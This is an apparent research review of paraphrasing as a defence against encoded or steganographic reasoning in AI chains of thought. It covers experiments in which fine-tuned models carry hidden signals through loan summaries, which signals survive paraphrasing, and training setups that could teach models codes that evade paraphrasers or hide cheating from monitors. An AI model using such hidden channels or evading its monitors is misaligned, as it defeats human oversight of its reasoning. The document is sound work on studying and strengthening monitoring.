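*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in a simpler task, where models saw the original and the shortened text together and had to list the missing lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 96% on number sequences but only 40% on code changes, on a scale that penalises both missed lines and false reports. Claude and two other models scored at least 86% when the researchers inserted lines into poems or code instead of removing them. These models are now old, but Fox and colleagues'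 results suggest that the gap remains.

### Answering a question from both texts

A downstream task tests whether a reader can still use the text after paraphrasing. Researchers have a model answer the same question from the original and then from the paraphrase, and compare the answers. Anwar and colleagues did this with loan decisions, using summaries without a hidden code so that any change in accuracy came from damage to the content.

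This measure ignores harmless rewording and counts an error only if it affects the answer, so it misses errors that don't matter to the chosen question. In the pump example, all three sentences give the same answer to the question about noon, and only the question about half an hour reveals the wrong unit.

A capable model may still answer correctly when the paraphrase contains an error, because it can correct the error or work out the answer itself. Average accuracy can also stay the same when one kind of mistake becomes more common and another becomes less common. Researchers therefore need to compare the answers item by item and report the two kinds of mistake separately.

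### How often models change ordinary text

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the task closest to a paraphraser's job. Five models paraphrased 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Depending on the model, 38% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases and 24% to 38% of the radiology paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original.

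Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. All but one of the models made at least half of the least certain scientific findings sound more certain. Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. On the radiology sentences, GPT-5.4 mini changed the certainty of 11%, the full GPT-5.4 changed 19% and Claude Opus 4.7 changed 27%.

These percentages include many slight shifts. A judge model made the comparisons, and the 129 people who checked a sample often disagreed with one another about which sentence was more certain. Still, the judge matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did. The rates were lower when the models rewrote or summarised longer texts, at 15% to 25% of claims in academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of sentences in radiology reports. However, Belem and colleagues validated the measurement on longer texts less thoroughly.

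Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for broadened claims in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it covered a whole category without a quantity, described a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had such a conclusion, compared with 40 of their summaries by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 46 by DeepSeek, 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 89 by Llama 3.3 70B.

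In one case, a trial found that a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, most of them on other treatment. Llama's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". For full medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries. Some of the counted changes are mild, such as "was associated" becoming "is associated". Summaries also have to omit details, so a paraphraser told to keep every detail should do better.

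However, instructions don't reliably fix the problem. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Belem and colleagues had more success when they added three instructions, including one to preserve certainty. The share of altered scientific paraphrases fell from 51% to 40%, and the models no longer raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

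The two studies also differ on the effect of randomness. When the models always chose the most likely next word, Peters and Chin-Yee saw fewer broadened claims, but Belem and colleagues saw more changes in certainty.

The largest sample on lost numbers comes from Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 models condense 4,000 abstracts into notes and then expand the notes again, which probably loses more than direct paraphrasing. On average, 75% to 90% of an abstract's numbers reappeared, depending on the model. Abstracts without numbers counted as perfect, so the share works out to roughly 63% to 86% for the two-thirds that had any. The count also overstates losses, because it treated 0.37 rewritten as 37% as missing. Average embedding similarity was between 0.90 and 0.95 for every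 model, high enough that the rewrites could easily be judged successful despite the lost numbers.

Two people compared 80 of these rewrites with the originals. They found dropped method names, a missing "weakly" before a reported increase, and a laboratory procedure that was not in the original.

A model can change an argument even when asked only for light edits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models student essays on self-driving cars with an expert's feedback. The models' edits moved the essays further in embedding space than the students' own revisions did, even when the request was for minimal edits. Embeddings respond strongly to wording, so this alone does not prove that the meaning changed. In a clearer example, a student had written that the benefits of the cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only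 to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready for the cars.

When better models damage a text, they mostly alter content rather than delete it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) attributes 70% to 73% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano to deleted content, but only 22% to 27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Checking the length of a paraphrase will therefore miss many of a frontier model's errors. A judge is more likely to catch them, since judges notice altered content more readily than missing content.

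### Why reasoning text is harder

Most of these studies used prose in which the author had already decided what to claim. A chain of thought also records guesses and failed attempts, so it contains many tentative statements, which models often make more certain when they rewrite them. A paraphraser can easily change "Maybe the user wants the annual figure" to "The user wants the annual figure", which makes a passing thought look like a decision.

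Lines of reasoning that the model abandons cause a further problem. Suppose a model writes: "Assume the pump ran all night. Then the tank was full by six. But the log shows that the pump stopped at midnight, so this is wrong." If a paraphraser drops the last sentence, the remaining text follows reasoning that the model rejected. A checker that looks up each sentence of the paraphrase in the original will miss this error.

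Two-way entailment also works badly when the original assumes something and later rejects it. If the checker treats both the assumption and its rejection as claims, the original contradicts itself. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so the original would entail any paraphrase. A sound check has to record whether each statement was asserted, only supposed, or withdrawn.

Small changes to symbols or intermediate values can alter a result. Renaming x to y throughout a calculation is harmless, but renaming only one occurrence can break it. Rounding 0.4996 to 0.5 would rarely matter in an essay, but if a later step multiplies the value by 10,000, the result changes from 4,996 to 5,000 and fails an exact-match test. A checker that looks only for the original value will miss a change if the paraphraser left that value intact elsewhere in the text.

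Even a small error rate is serious in a long text. Suppose a paraphraser changes the certainty of 2% of sentences, the lowest rate that Belem and colleagues found in radiology reports, and that these errors are independent. A chain of thought with 100 sentences would then have an 87% chance of containing at least one such error. A single verdict on whether the whole text kept its meaning would nearly always be "no", or would depend on how much the judge chose to overlook. Counting errors claim by claim and marking the ones that later steps rely on is more informative.

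## What light and heavy rewriting remove and what they damage

Anwar and colleagues used the same texts to measure what paraphrasing removes and what it damages. They compared a light paraphraser, instructed to keep structure and detail, with a heavy one, instructed to disrupt every possible carrier of a hidden signal.

### The loan-summary experiment

In a task from Anwar and colleagues, a model reads a loan application and writes a summary. In a separate run, it sees only the summary and has to accept or reject the applicant. They built the data so that the applicant's nationality always determined the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. A model that is right much more than 70% of the time must be getting the nationality from a hidden signal in the summary.

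They planted six such signals, each in its own copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. The two layout signals were the style of headings and the style of lists. The two wording signals were the choice of synonyms and of grammatical construction. The two meaning signals were the topics a summary covered and its favourable or unfavourable slant on the same facts. Each copy learned its signal from examples that contained it. Before any paraphrasing, every copy decoded its signal perfectly.

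The base model, without this training, then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries per signal under each prompt. Anwar and colleagues adapted the light prompt from one that Anthropic used on mathematical reasoning. The light prompt instructs the paraphraser to keep the order of the steps and every detail, including dead ends, but to use stock phrases and plain numbered lists. The heavy prompt instructs it to assume that any surface feature could hide a message, and to choose its own vocabulary and sentence boundaries, as well as its own order where order doesn't matter.

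The heavy prompt is as strict about meaning as the light one. The paraphraser must keep every fact, figure and hedge, and may not add anything. The prompt allowed none of the errors described below.

### What each prompt removed

The table gives the share of loan decisions that the trained decoder got right after paraphrasing and the share of paraphrases that a judge model rated faithful.

| Signal | Decoded, light | Decoded, heavy | Faithful, light | Faithful, heavy |
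|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings (layout) | 100% | 61% | 98% | 88% |
| Lists (layout) | 96% | 74% | 96% | 88% |
| Synonyms (wording) | 84% | 38% | 95% | 76% |
| Grammar (wording) | 50% | 52% | 100% | 84% |
| Coverage (meaning) | 100% | 95% | 97% | 81% |
| Slant (meaning) | 100% | 100% | 94% | 86% |

The light prompt fully removed only the grammar signal. Its failure on lists is surprising, because it requires numbered lists and forbids bullet points, which should have standardised the format. But it also requires the paraphraser to keep the exact structure of the original. The paraphraser turned a bulleted list into a numbered one in one published sample but kept the bullets in another.

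The heavy prompt weakened all four layout and wording signals but barely affected the two meaning signals. The paraphraser also didn't follow the prompt consistently. One sample kept the original's unusual heading style, although the prompt asks for conventional formatting.

Each layout or wording signal depended on a single feature, which made it easier to remove than a real code that might spread its message over several. But the models had learned these signals from clean, consistent examples, which made them harder to remove. Anwar and colleagues conclude only that paraphrasing can fail, and they concede that a signal that emerges by itself during reinforcement learning may be noisier and easier to disrupt.

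### Does 38% count as removal?

Heavy paraphrasing cut decoding accuracy for the synonym signal by 62 percentage points to 38%, the largest drop in the experiment. With two equally common answers, a decoder that has lost the signal should score about 50%. Repeated runs varied by only about 2 points, which is too little to explain the 12-point shortfall.

A decoder that is wrong more often than chance still recovers information, because reversing its answers would make them right 62% of the time. This probably happens because the paraphraser tends to swap certain words for their counterparts, a milder version of always swapping "big" and "large". In one of the published samples, the heavy paraphrase replaces the word that carried the signal with its counterpart.

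The surviving signal is weak, at about 0.04 bits per summary. It would hardly affect a single loan decision, since the finances are a better guide. But a writer could repeat a message in 25 summaries. If the errors were independent and equally common in both directions, a reader who took a majority vote of the reversed answers would recover the message about nine times in ten.

A reader who doesn't know the code provides another useful baseline besides chance, getting 68% to 70% of the decisions right from the finances alone. The trained decoder did worse than this on headings, synonyms and grammar, presumably because it had learned to rely on the signal and ignore the finances. Its 74% on lists is hard to interpret because it is only slightly better than that reader's score.

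The decoding scores therefore measure how much paraphrasing hurt the performance of one decoder, which was trained only on unparaphrased summaries. A stricter test of removal would train a new decoder on the paraphrases and check whether it did better than it could from the finances alone. For synonyms, the new decoder might learn the reversed code, and so could a model trained on paraphrases in Anthropic's test. The heavy prompt weakened and partly inverted the synonym signal but did not remove it.

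### What heavy rewriting damaged

To measure damage, Anwar and colleagues had the base model compare 100 paraphrases per signal and prompt with their originals. It checked the figures and employment details, looked for additions and omissions, and then labeled each paraphrase "preserved" or "degraded". Overall, it judged that 97% of the light paraphrases and 84% of the heavy ones preserved the meaning.

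The published samples of degraded paraphrases include these changes:

| Original | Heavy paraphrase | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Annual expenses of $18,742 | Monthly expenditures of $18,742 | Spending becomes twelve times as high |
| A loan of 50.8% of income | "roughly half" | A precise figure becomes vague |
| 12 years in the role | "a decade and a half" | Three extra years |
| Full-time work | A "permanent position" | A statement about hours becomes one about job security |
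| Expenses of $71,190 against income of $50,671 | Costs "surpass" earnings | The size of the shortfall disappears |

A careful reader could catch the error in the paraphrase with the monthly expenses, because it contradicts the later statement that earnings exceed costs by $9,658 a year. The "decade and a half" should also raise doubts, because the same paraphrase gives the applicant's age as 22, though even the original 12 years is hard to believe at that age. But a reader without the original would have no reason to suspect that "permanent position" had replaced "full-time".

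Some of the damage affects the argument more than the facts. One original says that while a loan's ratio is below the usual threshold for high risk, the applicant's expenses leave little to spare. The heavy paraphrase changes "while" to "since", as if the low ratio explained the expenses. In a chain of thought, a wrong connective like this could make an objection look like a reason. The same paraphrase also breaks off in the second of three sections.

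One of Anwar and colleagues' examples of lost precision is mistaken. They cite "$11,457" becoming "more than $11,000", but the original text in their published sample contains both figures, and the heavy paraphrase keeps both.

The 84% figure is also uncertain. The judge seems to have marked one paraphrase as degraded mainly because it spelled out numbers in words, although every number was correct. Such false alarms would make the damage look worse than it is. The judge could just as plausibly have missed real damage, since judge models often overlook omissions and often approve an altered claim when the surrounding text has also changed. The judge was also the same base model as the paraphraser. If that model uses "full-time" and "permanent" interchangeably when it writes, it may also accept the swap when it judges.

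With 100 pairs per cell, a measured 76% is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 84%, so the ranking of the six signals is not reliable. The overall difference between the two prompts is based on 600 pairs per prompt and is far too large to be due to chance.

Anwar and colleagues attribute the damage to the amount of rewriting. This fits the comparison between prompts, where 68% to 84% of the word pairs in the heavy paraphrases were new, against 27% to 54% in the light ones. It fits the comparison between signals less well, because heavy paraphrases of the slant summaries had more new word pairs than those of the coverage summaries (83% against 68%) but also passed more often (86% against 81%). The light prompt also contains repeated instructions not to lose any detail, which could themselves protect the meaning.

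A loan summary is only a few short paragraphs long. If each passage of that length in a chain of thought had the same independent chance of being degraded, the chance of at least one degraded passage in ten would be 83% under the heavy prompt and 26% under the light one.

Neither prompt removed the encoded reasoning while preserving the text's meaning. Anwar and colleagues tried only two prompts and one fairly small model, so their result alone doesn't show that the two goals always conflict. But Dineen and colleagues saw a similar conflict with a frontier model. Its rewrites cut a covert receiver's accuracy from 98.8% to 45% (guessing gives 25%), but changed a fact in 45 of 160 cases.

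For layout signals, the conflict is largely avoidable. A short program could standardise headings and lists without changing any figures. The heavy prompt has one model change everything at once, so it rewords the income and expenses even in a summary whose only hidden signal is its list style. Wording signals are harder to remove safely because the paraphraser has to determine whether two expressions mean the same thing, and it can wrongly treat "full-time" and "permanent" as equivalent.

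### Why the errors favoured acceptance

To see whether the damage affected decisions, Anwar and colleagues used 2,000 summaries without any planted signal. They trained a separate reader on ordinary summaries and compared its decisions before and after paraphrasing.

| Version | All loans | Loans to accept | Loans to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Light paraphrase | 67% | 69% | 66% |
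| Heavy paraphrase | 66% | 74% | 59% |

Overall accuracy fell by only 3 points under the heavy prompt, but the reader wrongly approved 41% of the loans it should have rejected, up from 33%. Its improvement on the loans it should have accepted is small enough to be chance, and doesn't suggest that the paraphrases were clearer. The reader approved more applicants of both kinds and became slightly worse at telling them apart.

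Anwar and colleagues attribute this to the details that vague language leaves out. The case for rejecting an applicant usually depends on specific financial problems, such as high expenses or a negative cash flow. An applicant who earns $50,671 and spends $71,190 is overspending by 40%, but a reader who learns only that costs exceed earnings can't tell this from a trivial shortfall. The case for accepting often depends on qualities that can be described without figures, such as a degree or long service.

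The published samples partly support this explanation. Where the heavy paraphraser rounded an applicant's years of service, it rounded up, turning both 8 and 9 years into a decade and 12 into a decade and a half. It also replaced "full-time" with "permanent", which sounds safer. But not all the errors help the applicant. One gives monthly expenses of $18,742, about $225,000 a year, for someone who earns $28,400.

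The same study suggests another possible explanation. Heavy paraphrasing produces an unfamiliar style, which can push this reader towards acceptance even when the content is intact. When the reader was given the summaries with the heading signal, which were longer and more analytical than those it had trained on, it tended to accept applicants regardless of their finances. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it first rewrote each summary in its own style.

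Anwar and colleagues treat the change in accuracy as a measure of lost content alone, but the unfamiliar style of the paraphrases could also affect accuracy. Training a second reader on heavy paraphrases would help to separate the two causes. If it still approved too many bad loans, the paraphrases would probably be missing the information needed to reject them. If it didn't, the first reader's errors would mostly have come from the style.

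The direction of the bias may also be specific to loans. In a setting where approvals depend on precise figures and refusals depend on general impressions, the same kind of vagueness could lead to too many refusals.

### Must a signal in the meaning survive?

The meaning signals survived heavy paraphrasing almost completely, although most of the word pairs around them were new. Anwar and colleagues argue that this has to happen:

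1. A meaning signal depends only on what the text says.
2. A perfect paraphrase says the same thing as the original.
3. A reader who could work out the signal from the original can therefore work it out from the paraphrase.

The idea is older than language models. Craver (1998), in *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden*, described "supraliminal" channels, which are designed to withstand a censor who alters messages. For example, a picture's subject can carry a short message because the subject stays the same even if the censor adds a lot of noise.

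The argument is valid, but its second step requires the paraphraser to keep all of the meaning. If the paraphraser keeps only what the task needs, the signal survives only if a reader can infer it from what remains. For example, a summary might encode a signal by calling a master's degree a sign of either ability or overqualification. A paraphraser that reported the degree but dropped the comment would remove the signal.

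The coverage signal might be even easier to remove, because it relied partly on topics that the loan application never mentioned. A paraphraser with access to the application could delete anything not based on it. Neither prompt that Anwar and colleagues tested gave the paraphraser the application, and both told it to keep everything in the summary. Their result therefore doesn't show how well meaning signals would survive a prompt like Roger and Greenblatt's context-aware one, which keeps only information relevant to the question.

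The argument also depends on the paraphraser and the hidden reader interpreting the text the same way. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) notes that a paraphraser may misjudge which parts of the text carry the hidden message, and scramble that message while preserving only the apparent meaning. If a writer signals something by choosing one of two equally good examples, a paraphraser may treat the choice as irrelevant to the meaning and substitute another example.

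Messages hidden in reasoning text don't always survive paraphrasing. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) recovered 89% to 99% of messages hidden in the content of science answers after ordinary paraphrasing, but only 30% to 86% of those in maths answers. Paraphrasers that knew which kind of content to flatten cut recovery on the science questions by a further 58 to 72 points. However, this defence requires the paraphraser to know or guess what it is looking for, and much of the appeal of paraphrasing is that it shouldn't need to.

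Some signals would survive even a paraphraser that keeps only relevant content. If a problem has two valid solutions, a model's choice of which to try first can carry one bit of information, and a paraphraser can't hide that choice without replacing the reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) warns that even very strong paraphrasing can't rule out steganographic reasoning.

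Keeping only relevant content also means that someone has to decide what is relevant. In the loan decision, a comment about overqualification might be padding, a hidden signal or a genuine concern. Discarding such comments removes more possible signals, but may also remove what a monitor needs to see.

A monitor may still be able to read a meaning signal that survives paraphrasing. In a separate loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to vary the tone of its summaries. The original model, without that training, used the tone as well as the trained one did, and both made the right decision about 88% of the time. By contrast, a reader without the code gained almost nothing from the planted slant signal. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether a monitor can read a surviving signal.

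Loan summaries also leave more room for slant and selective coverage than mathematical derivations do. Each of the six planted signals carried a single fact that the model already knew, which Schulz and colleagues would call messaging. Encoded reasoning depends on a series of hidden results, so a paraphraser might disrupt it by garbling only some of them.

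## Paraphrasing while the model is still reasoning

To disrupt encoded reasoning, a paraphraser has to rewrite the chain of thought while the model is still producing it. By the time the chain is finished, the model has already used anything encoded in the original wording.

### The rewriting loop

1. The model writes a passage and stops.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the passage.
3. The system deletes the original, along with the internal state that the model computed while writing it.
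4. The model reads the question and the rewritten text so far, then writes the next passage.

The cycle repeats until the model gives its answer, which it bases only on rewritten text. The third step is easy to overlook, but it matters because a language model normally stores the results of processing each earlier word to avoid repeating the work. If the system kept the results from the original wording, the model could still use a hidden signal that the paraphraser had removed from the text.

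When a paraphraser rewrites each passage before the model continues, the model can use a hidden result from one passage in the next only if the result survives the rewrite. Suppose a hidden calculation has to carry 12 bits from each step to the next, and 3 bits per passage get through. The model would then need four passages to pass on a single result. If the paraphraser rewrote the text only once, after the model had finished reasoning, the model could pass on a result in every sentence.

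This limit applies only between passages. Within a passage, the model reads its own words unaltered and may complete several hidden steps before the next paraphrase. The limit also depends on how well the paraphraser removes hidden signals. Signals like the slant and coverage that survived in the loan summaries of Anwar and colleagues could survive every paraphrase.

### Where to cut and how much to rewrite

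Paraphrasing shorter passages leaves less room for hidden steps, but it interrupts the model more often and gives the paraphraser less context. If a passage ends right after "Assume the pump ran all night", the paraphraser doesn't see the later sentence that withdraws the assumption, and may restate the assumption as a fact.

Cutting the reasoning after a fixed number of words can split an equation. Cutting at paragraph breaks avoids this, but the model chooses where its paragraphs end, so the length of a passage could carry a little hidden information.

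After each new passage, the paraphraser can rewrite only that passage or everything so far. For 50 passages of 1,000 words, rewriting only the newest passage each time adds up to 50,000 words. Rewriting everything adds up to 1,275,000, because the paraphraser goes over the first passage 50 times, the second 49 times, and so on. Rewriting everything may produce a more consistent style, but it gives early facts many more chances to change.

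Paraphrasing during reasoning also adds a delay, because the model has to wait for each rewrite. A paraphraser preparing a copy for a monitor can work in the background. If the paraphraser writes twice as fast as the model and keeps each passage the same length, the reasoning takes at least 50% longer.

### Effects on accuracy, doubt and length

Early evidence suggested that rewriting does little harm. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They had a language model paraphrase the beginning of each chain of thought, and the original model then continued from the paraphrase. The paraphraser didn't see the question, so it was unlikely to steer the text towards the right answer. On almost all the tasks, accuracy stayed close to its original level.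 Lanham and colleagues concluded that the benefit of reasoning was unlikely to come from information encoded in its phrasing.

However, the model's reasoning chains averaged only four sentences and often added little to its accuracy. Reasoning raised accuracy by 15 percentage points on algebra problems but by less than 1 point on easy science questions, where a damaged chain could hardly affect the score. Accuracy can also stay the same when a paraphrase loses information. In one of the paper's sample paraphrases, the original reasoning gives option C as the answer, but the paraphrase names no option. A model continuing from that paraphrase could work out the answer again.

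In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that rewriting does affect modern reasoning models, which write much longer chains. They gave nine open-weight models maths, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. The researchers cut each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and altered it in one of seven ways. The model then continued eight times from each altered version.

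In the paraphrase condition, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote everything before the cut, with instructions to preserve all the information. The other alterations affected only the last step, such as adding a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, or replacing the step with an unrelated encyclopedia paragraph.

The models usually still reached the right answer, but on the maths problems, paraphrasing lowered their success more consistently than any other alteration, including the deliberate errors. On science and logic, inserted noise did more harm. The paraphraser changed far more text than the other alterations did, so these results don't prove that a faithful rewording is worse than a false statement.

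Von Recum and colleagues suspect that the paraphraser removed useful doubt. In ordinary reasoning, a classifier labelled 15.3% of sentences as doubting what came before, as in "Wait, is that correct?" This fell to 6.8% in the paraphrased text, and when the models continued from that text, only 7.6% of their sentences expressed doubt. The paraphrases may therefore have made the models less likely to check their work. Most other alterations increased doubt. For example, a model given a paragraph about the American Civil War in the middle of a maths problem wrote that it was off topic and returned to the problem.

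The evidence for this explanation is limited. In a validation test, the classifier flagged 12% of sentences that expressed no doubt, so the true rates are probably lower and the size of the fall is uncertain. Von Recum and colleagues also tried adding the word "Wait" after the cut. This raised the share of logic problems that a model solved in most of its attempts by 3 percentage points after the earliest rewrites, but by only 0.2 points after the latest. Adding the word also helped after most other alterations, so its effect doesn't show that missing doubt caused the loss.

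The results on length are harder to interpret. After paraphrasing, reported reasoning length fell by 22% to 62% in seven of the nine models, but it more than tripled in Llama-Nemotron-8B and more than quadrupled in Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Phi-4's reasoning grew even more after every other alteration, so its increase wasn't specific to paraphrasing.

The size of the reductions may be partly an artefact. The figures average over all five cuts, so about half of the original reasoning came before the cut. Even a model that stopped immediately after the rewrite could shorten the total by only about 50%, unless the rewrite was shorter than the original. Yet the totals for three models fell by about 60%. Von Recum and colleagues say they excluded inserted text from the count. If they excluded the whole rewritten part, a fall of 50% would mean no change in how much the model wrote after the cut.

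Some of the loss in accuracy may come from semantic drift. Von Recum and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare 100 paraphrases per subject with their originals. It judged the reasoning steps equivalent in 98% of the science paraphrases, 93% of the maths ones and 92% of the logic ones. The true share of faulty paraphrases may be higher, because a judge that looks for equivalent steps can accept a paraphrase that leaves out many of the doubts expressed in the original.

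Paraphrasing could also reduce the model's accuracy because reasoning in an unfamiliar style may be harder for it to continue, even if the content is correct. Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity could distinguish paraphrased reasoning from the model's own with up to 99.6% accuracy.

Splitting the reasoning into blocks can also lower accuracy, even without paraphrasing. In an exploratory test, a Claude model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell by 7% when it was asked to split its thoughts into marked blocks. Anyone comparing the loop with uninterrupted reasoning could mistake such a loss for the effect of removing a hidden code. A fair test needs a comparison run that splits the reasoning in the same way but doesn't paraphrase it. Training the model beforehand to write in blocks would make the splitting less disruptive.

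Neither Lanham and colleagues nor von Recum and colleagues ran the full loop of repeated paraphrasing. Both rewrote the text only once before the model continued. Von Recum and colleagues also used only problems that every model could already solve. Paraphrasing might do more harm on harder problems, which leave less room for error.

### How drift accumulates

Drift can accumulate while the model is still reasoning, even if the paraphraser rewrites each passage only once. Suppose a model calculates early on that a tank holds 900 litres and needs this figure for its answer. It may restate the figure in many later passages, and the paraphraser rewrites each restatement.

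If each rewrite keeps the figure with probability 0.99, fifty rewrites keep it with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61. If the answer depends on fifty different facts, each rewritten once, the probability of keeping all of them is the same.

This calculation assumes that losses are independent, so a fact that has survived one rewrite is no more or less likely to survive the next. For the single figure, it also assumes that the model always works from its latest restatement and never recovers the figure once lost. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

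| What can happen to a fact | After 10 rewrites | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rewrite has a 1% chance of losing it for good | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| As above, but the model has a 10% chance of recovering a lost fact in each passage | 94% | 91% | 91% |
| Only the first rewrite can lose it, with a 1% chance | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Studies that repeatedly rewrite one text help show which assumptions are realistic. Their setup is closest to a loop that rewrites everything so far at each stop.

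In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters rephrase 30 news articles 100 times, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. The share of facts that matched the original fell steadily and had not clearly levelled off by the end. It fell faster when models took turns rephrasing.

The main experiments repeatedly translated texts into another language and back. One article began with a lorry driver fined after a load of slabs fell on a passing car. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus was fined instead, and after fifty the bus was compensated. Such errors would be serious in a chain of thought because the text still reads naturally after the parties have been swapped.

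When Mohamed and colleagues repeatedly translated articles into French and back with almost no randomness in word choice, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilised. With more randomness, it kept falling. Stricter instructions also preserved more facts. But reducing randomness could weaken the defence, because randomness is one way a paraphraser can destroy a signal hidden in the wording.

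In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that repeated paraphrasing soon settles into a cycle. They had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times. Each new version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier, so the text alternated between two groups of wordings. The pattern persisted when they varied the instructions, switched between models or made the output more random.

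For most models, embedding similarity to the original fell mainly at the first rewrite and changed little afterwards. This is evidence that losses are not independent across rewrites, because whatever survives the first rewrite seems more likely to survive the next. The survival rate over many rewrites could therefore be high even if the first one does noticeable damage.

But later rewrites can change a claim after the similarity score has levelled off. In one sample from Wang and colleagues, the original calls Australia the best country in the world. The first two paraphrases keep this claim, but the third calls Australia only "one of the finest places in the world".

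The cycles also suggest that rewriting the same passage several times removes little more hidden information than rewriting it once. After the first round, the models mostly exchanged synonyms, and each version became easy to predict from the next, so the later rewrites can't have removed much information about the earlier wording.

A model can correct some errors as it reasons. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps into a chain, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The two strongest models still answered about 99% of the problems correctly after five. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 94% after one wrong step to 85% after five, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 63% to 46%.

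This favours the table's second row for capable models, at least when the question itself exposes the error. Drift in a calculated value may be harder to repair. If the paraphraser changes the tank's 900 litres to 90, the model no longer has the original sentence and may have to repeat the calculation to notice the change. The altered figure would also appear in otherwise sensible text, unlike the inserted mistakes.

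### Paraphrasing during training

A paraphraser can also run while the reasoning model is being trained. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* argues that this could keep the reasoning readable. If the model begins to develop a private language, the paraphraser may misinterpret it and change the meaning. The model then performs worse and receives less reward, so training pushes it back towards language the paraphraser can interpret.

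In this role, semantic drift is useful because it penalises obscure writing. But it penalises whatever the paraphraser handles badly, even if a human would find it clear. If the paraphraser often damages unusual notation or careful qualifications, the model could learn to avoid them, even where they would have helped a monitor. The model could also learn to repeat important facts so that at least one copy survives, and repetition would protect hidden messages as well as honest reasoning.

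Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* forecast, proposed dividing the work among three models. In the roadmap's description, a "mind" reads the question and writes the reasoning, and a paraphraser produces several versions of it. A "mask" then reads the question and one of these versions and writes the answer. Training rewards good answers by updating the mind and the mask, but not the paraphraser.

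The separation addresses a problem with using one model for both reasoning and answering. If training penalises an answer for mentioning that the model cheated, the model may also stop mentioning cheating in its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. With separate weights, the mask can learn to write more acceptable answers without directly changing how the mind reasons. But if the mind's reward depends on the mask's answers, the mind could still learn to leave out thoughts that lead the mask to write something that scores poorly.

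Kokotajlo's design also lacks one protection that the loop provides, because the paraphraser works only between the mind and the mask. The mind can still read its own unaltered words, so it could do a calculation in encoded text and then state the result in plain English. The result would survive paraphrasing. To interrupt the calculation, the paraphraser would also have to rewrite the mind's text as the mind produced it.

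With enough training against a paraphraser, a model can learn to encode information in ways that survive paraphrasing. The roadmap first proposes training without a paraphraser and adding one only when the model is in use. If performance doesn't fall, developers can have some confidence that the model isn't relying on encoded reasoning. If training without a paraphraser does lead to encoded reasoning, developers could train with one paraphraser and deploy a very different one, since a code adapted to the first might fail against the second.

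A model trained without a paraphraser isn't used to interruptions or rewritten text, so adding one could hurt its performance even if it has no hidden code. Training with a paraphraser prepares the model better but also gives it a chance to learn a code that survives paraphrasing. Switching to a different paraphraser could disrupt that code, but it would also introduce a new style and different errors.

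The roadmap also describes "incremental steering", Caleb Biddulph's proposal for encouraging readable reasoning without rewriting it. The model in training starts the reasoning, and an unchanging model takes over at a random point. The first model is rewarded only for the last step before the handover, so it learns to write steps that the other model can use. This avoids drift from a paraphraser, although the two models might share habits that humans don't recognise. Nobody had implemented the idea when the roadmap appeared in October 2025.

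Current models can often continue one another's reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues switched models 30% of the way through a chain and measured the share of problems that the new model solved in most of its attempts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 93.8% when continuing from the stronger QwQ-32B's text and 94.0% when continuing from its own. This suggests that the Llama model didn't depend on a private code in its own text. But it could already solve all of these problems by itself, so it may not have needed much from the earlier reasoning.

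## Testing for encoded reasoning by training on paraphrases

A model that has learned to reason in one style may do worse when a paraphraser rewrites its reasoning partway through, even if it uses no hidden code. The paraphrase-and-distil test avoids this problem by training a new model on paraphrased reasoning. The new model learns to write in the paraphraser's style, so nothing has to rewrite its text while it works. If it solves problems as well as a model trained on the original reasoning, it probably did not need whatever the paraphraser removed.

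### How the test works

Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, applied the test to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in four steps:

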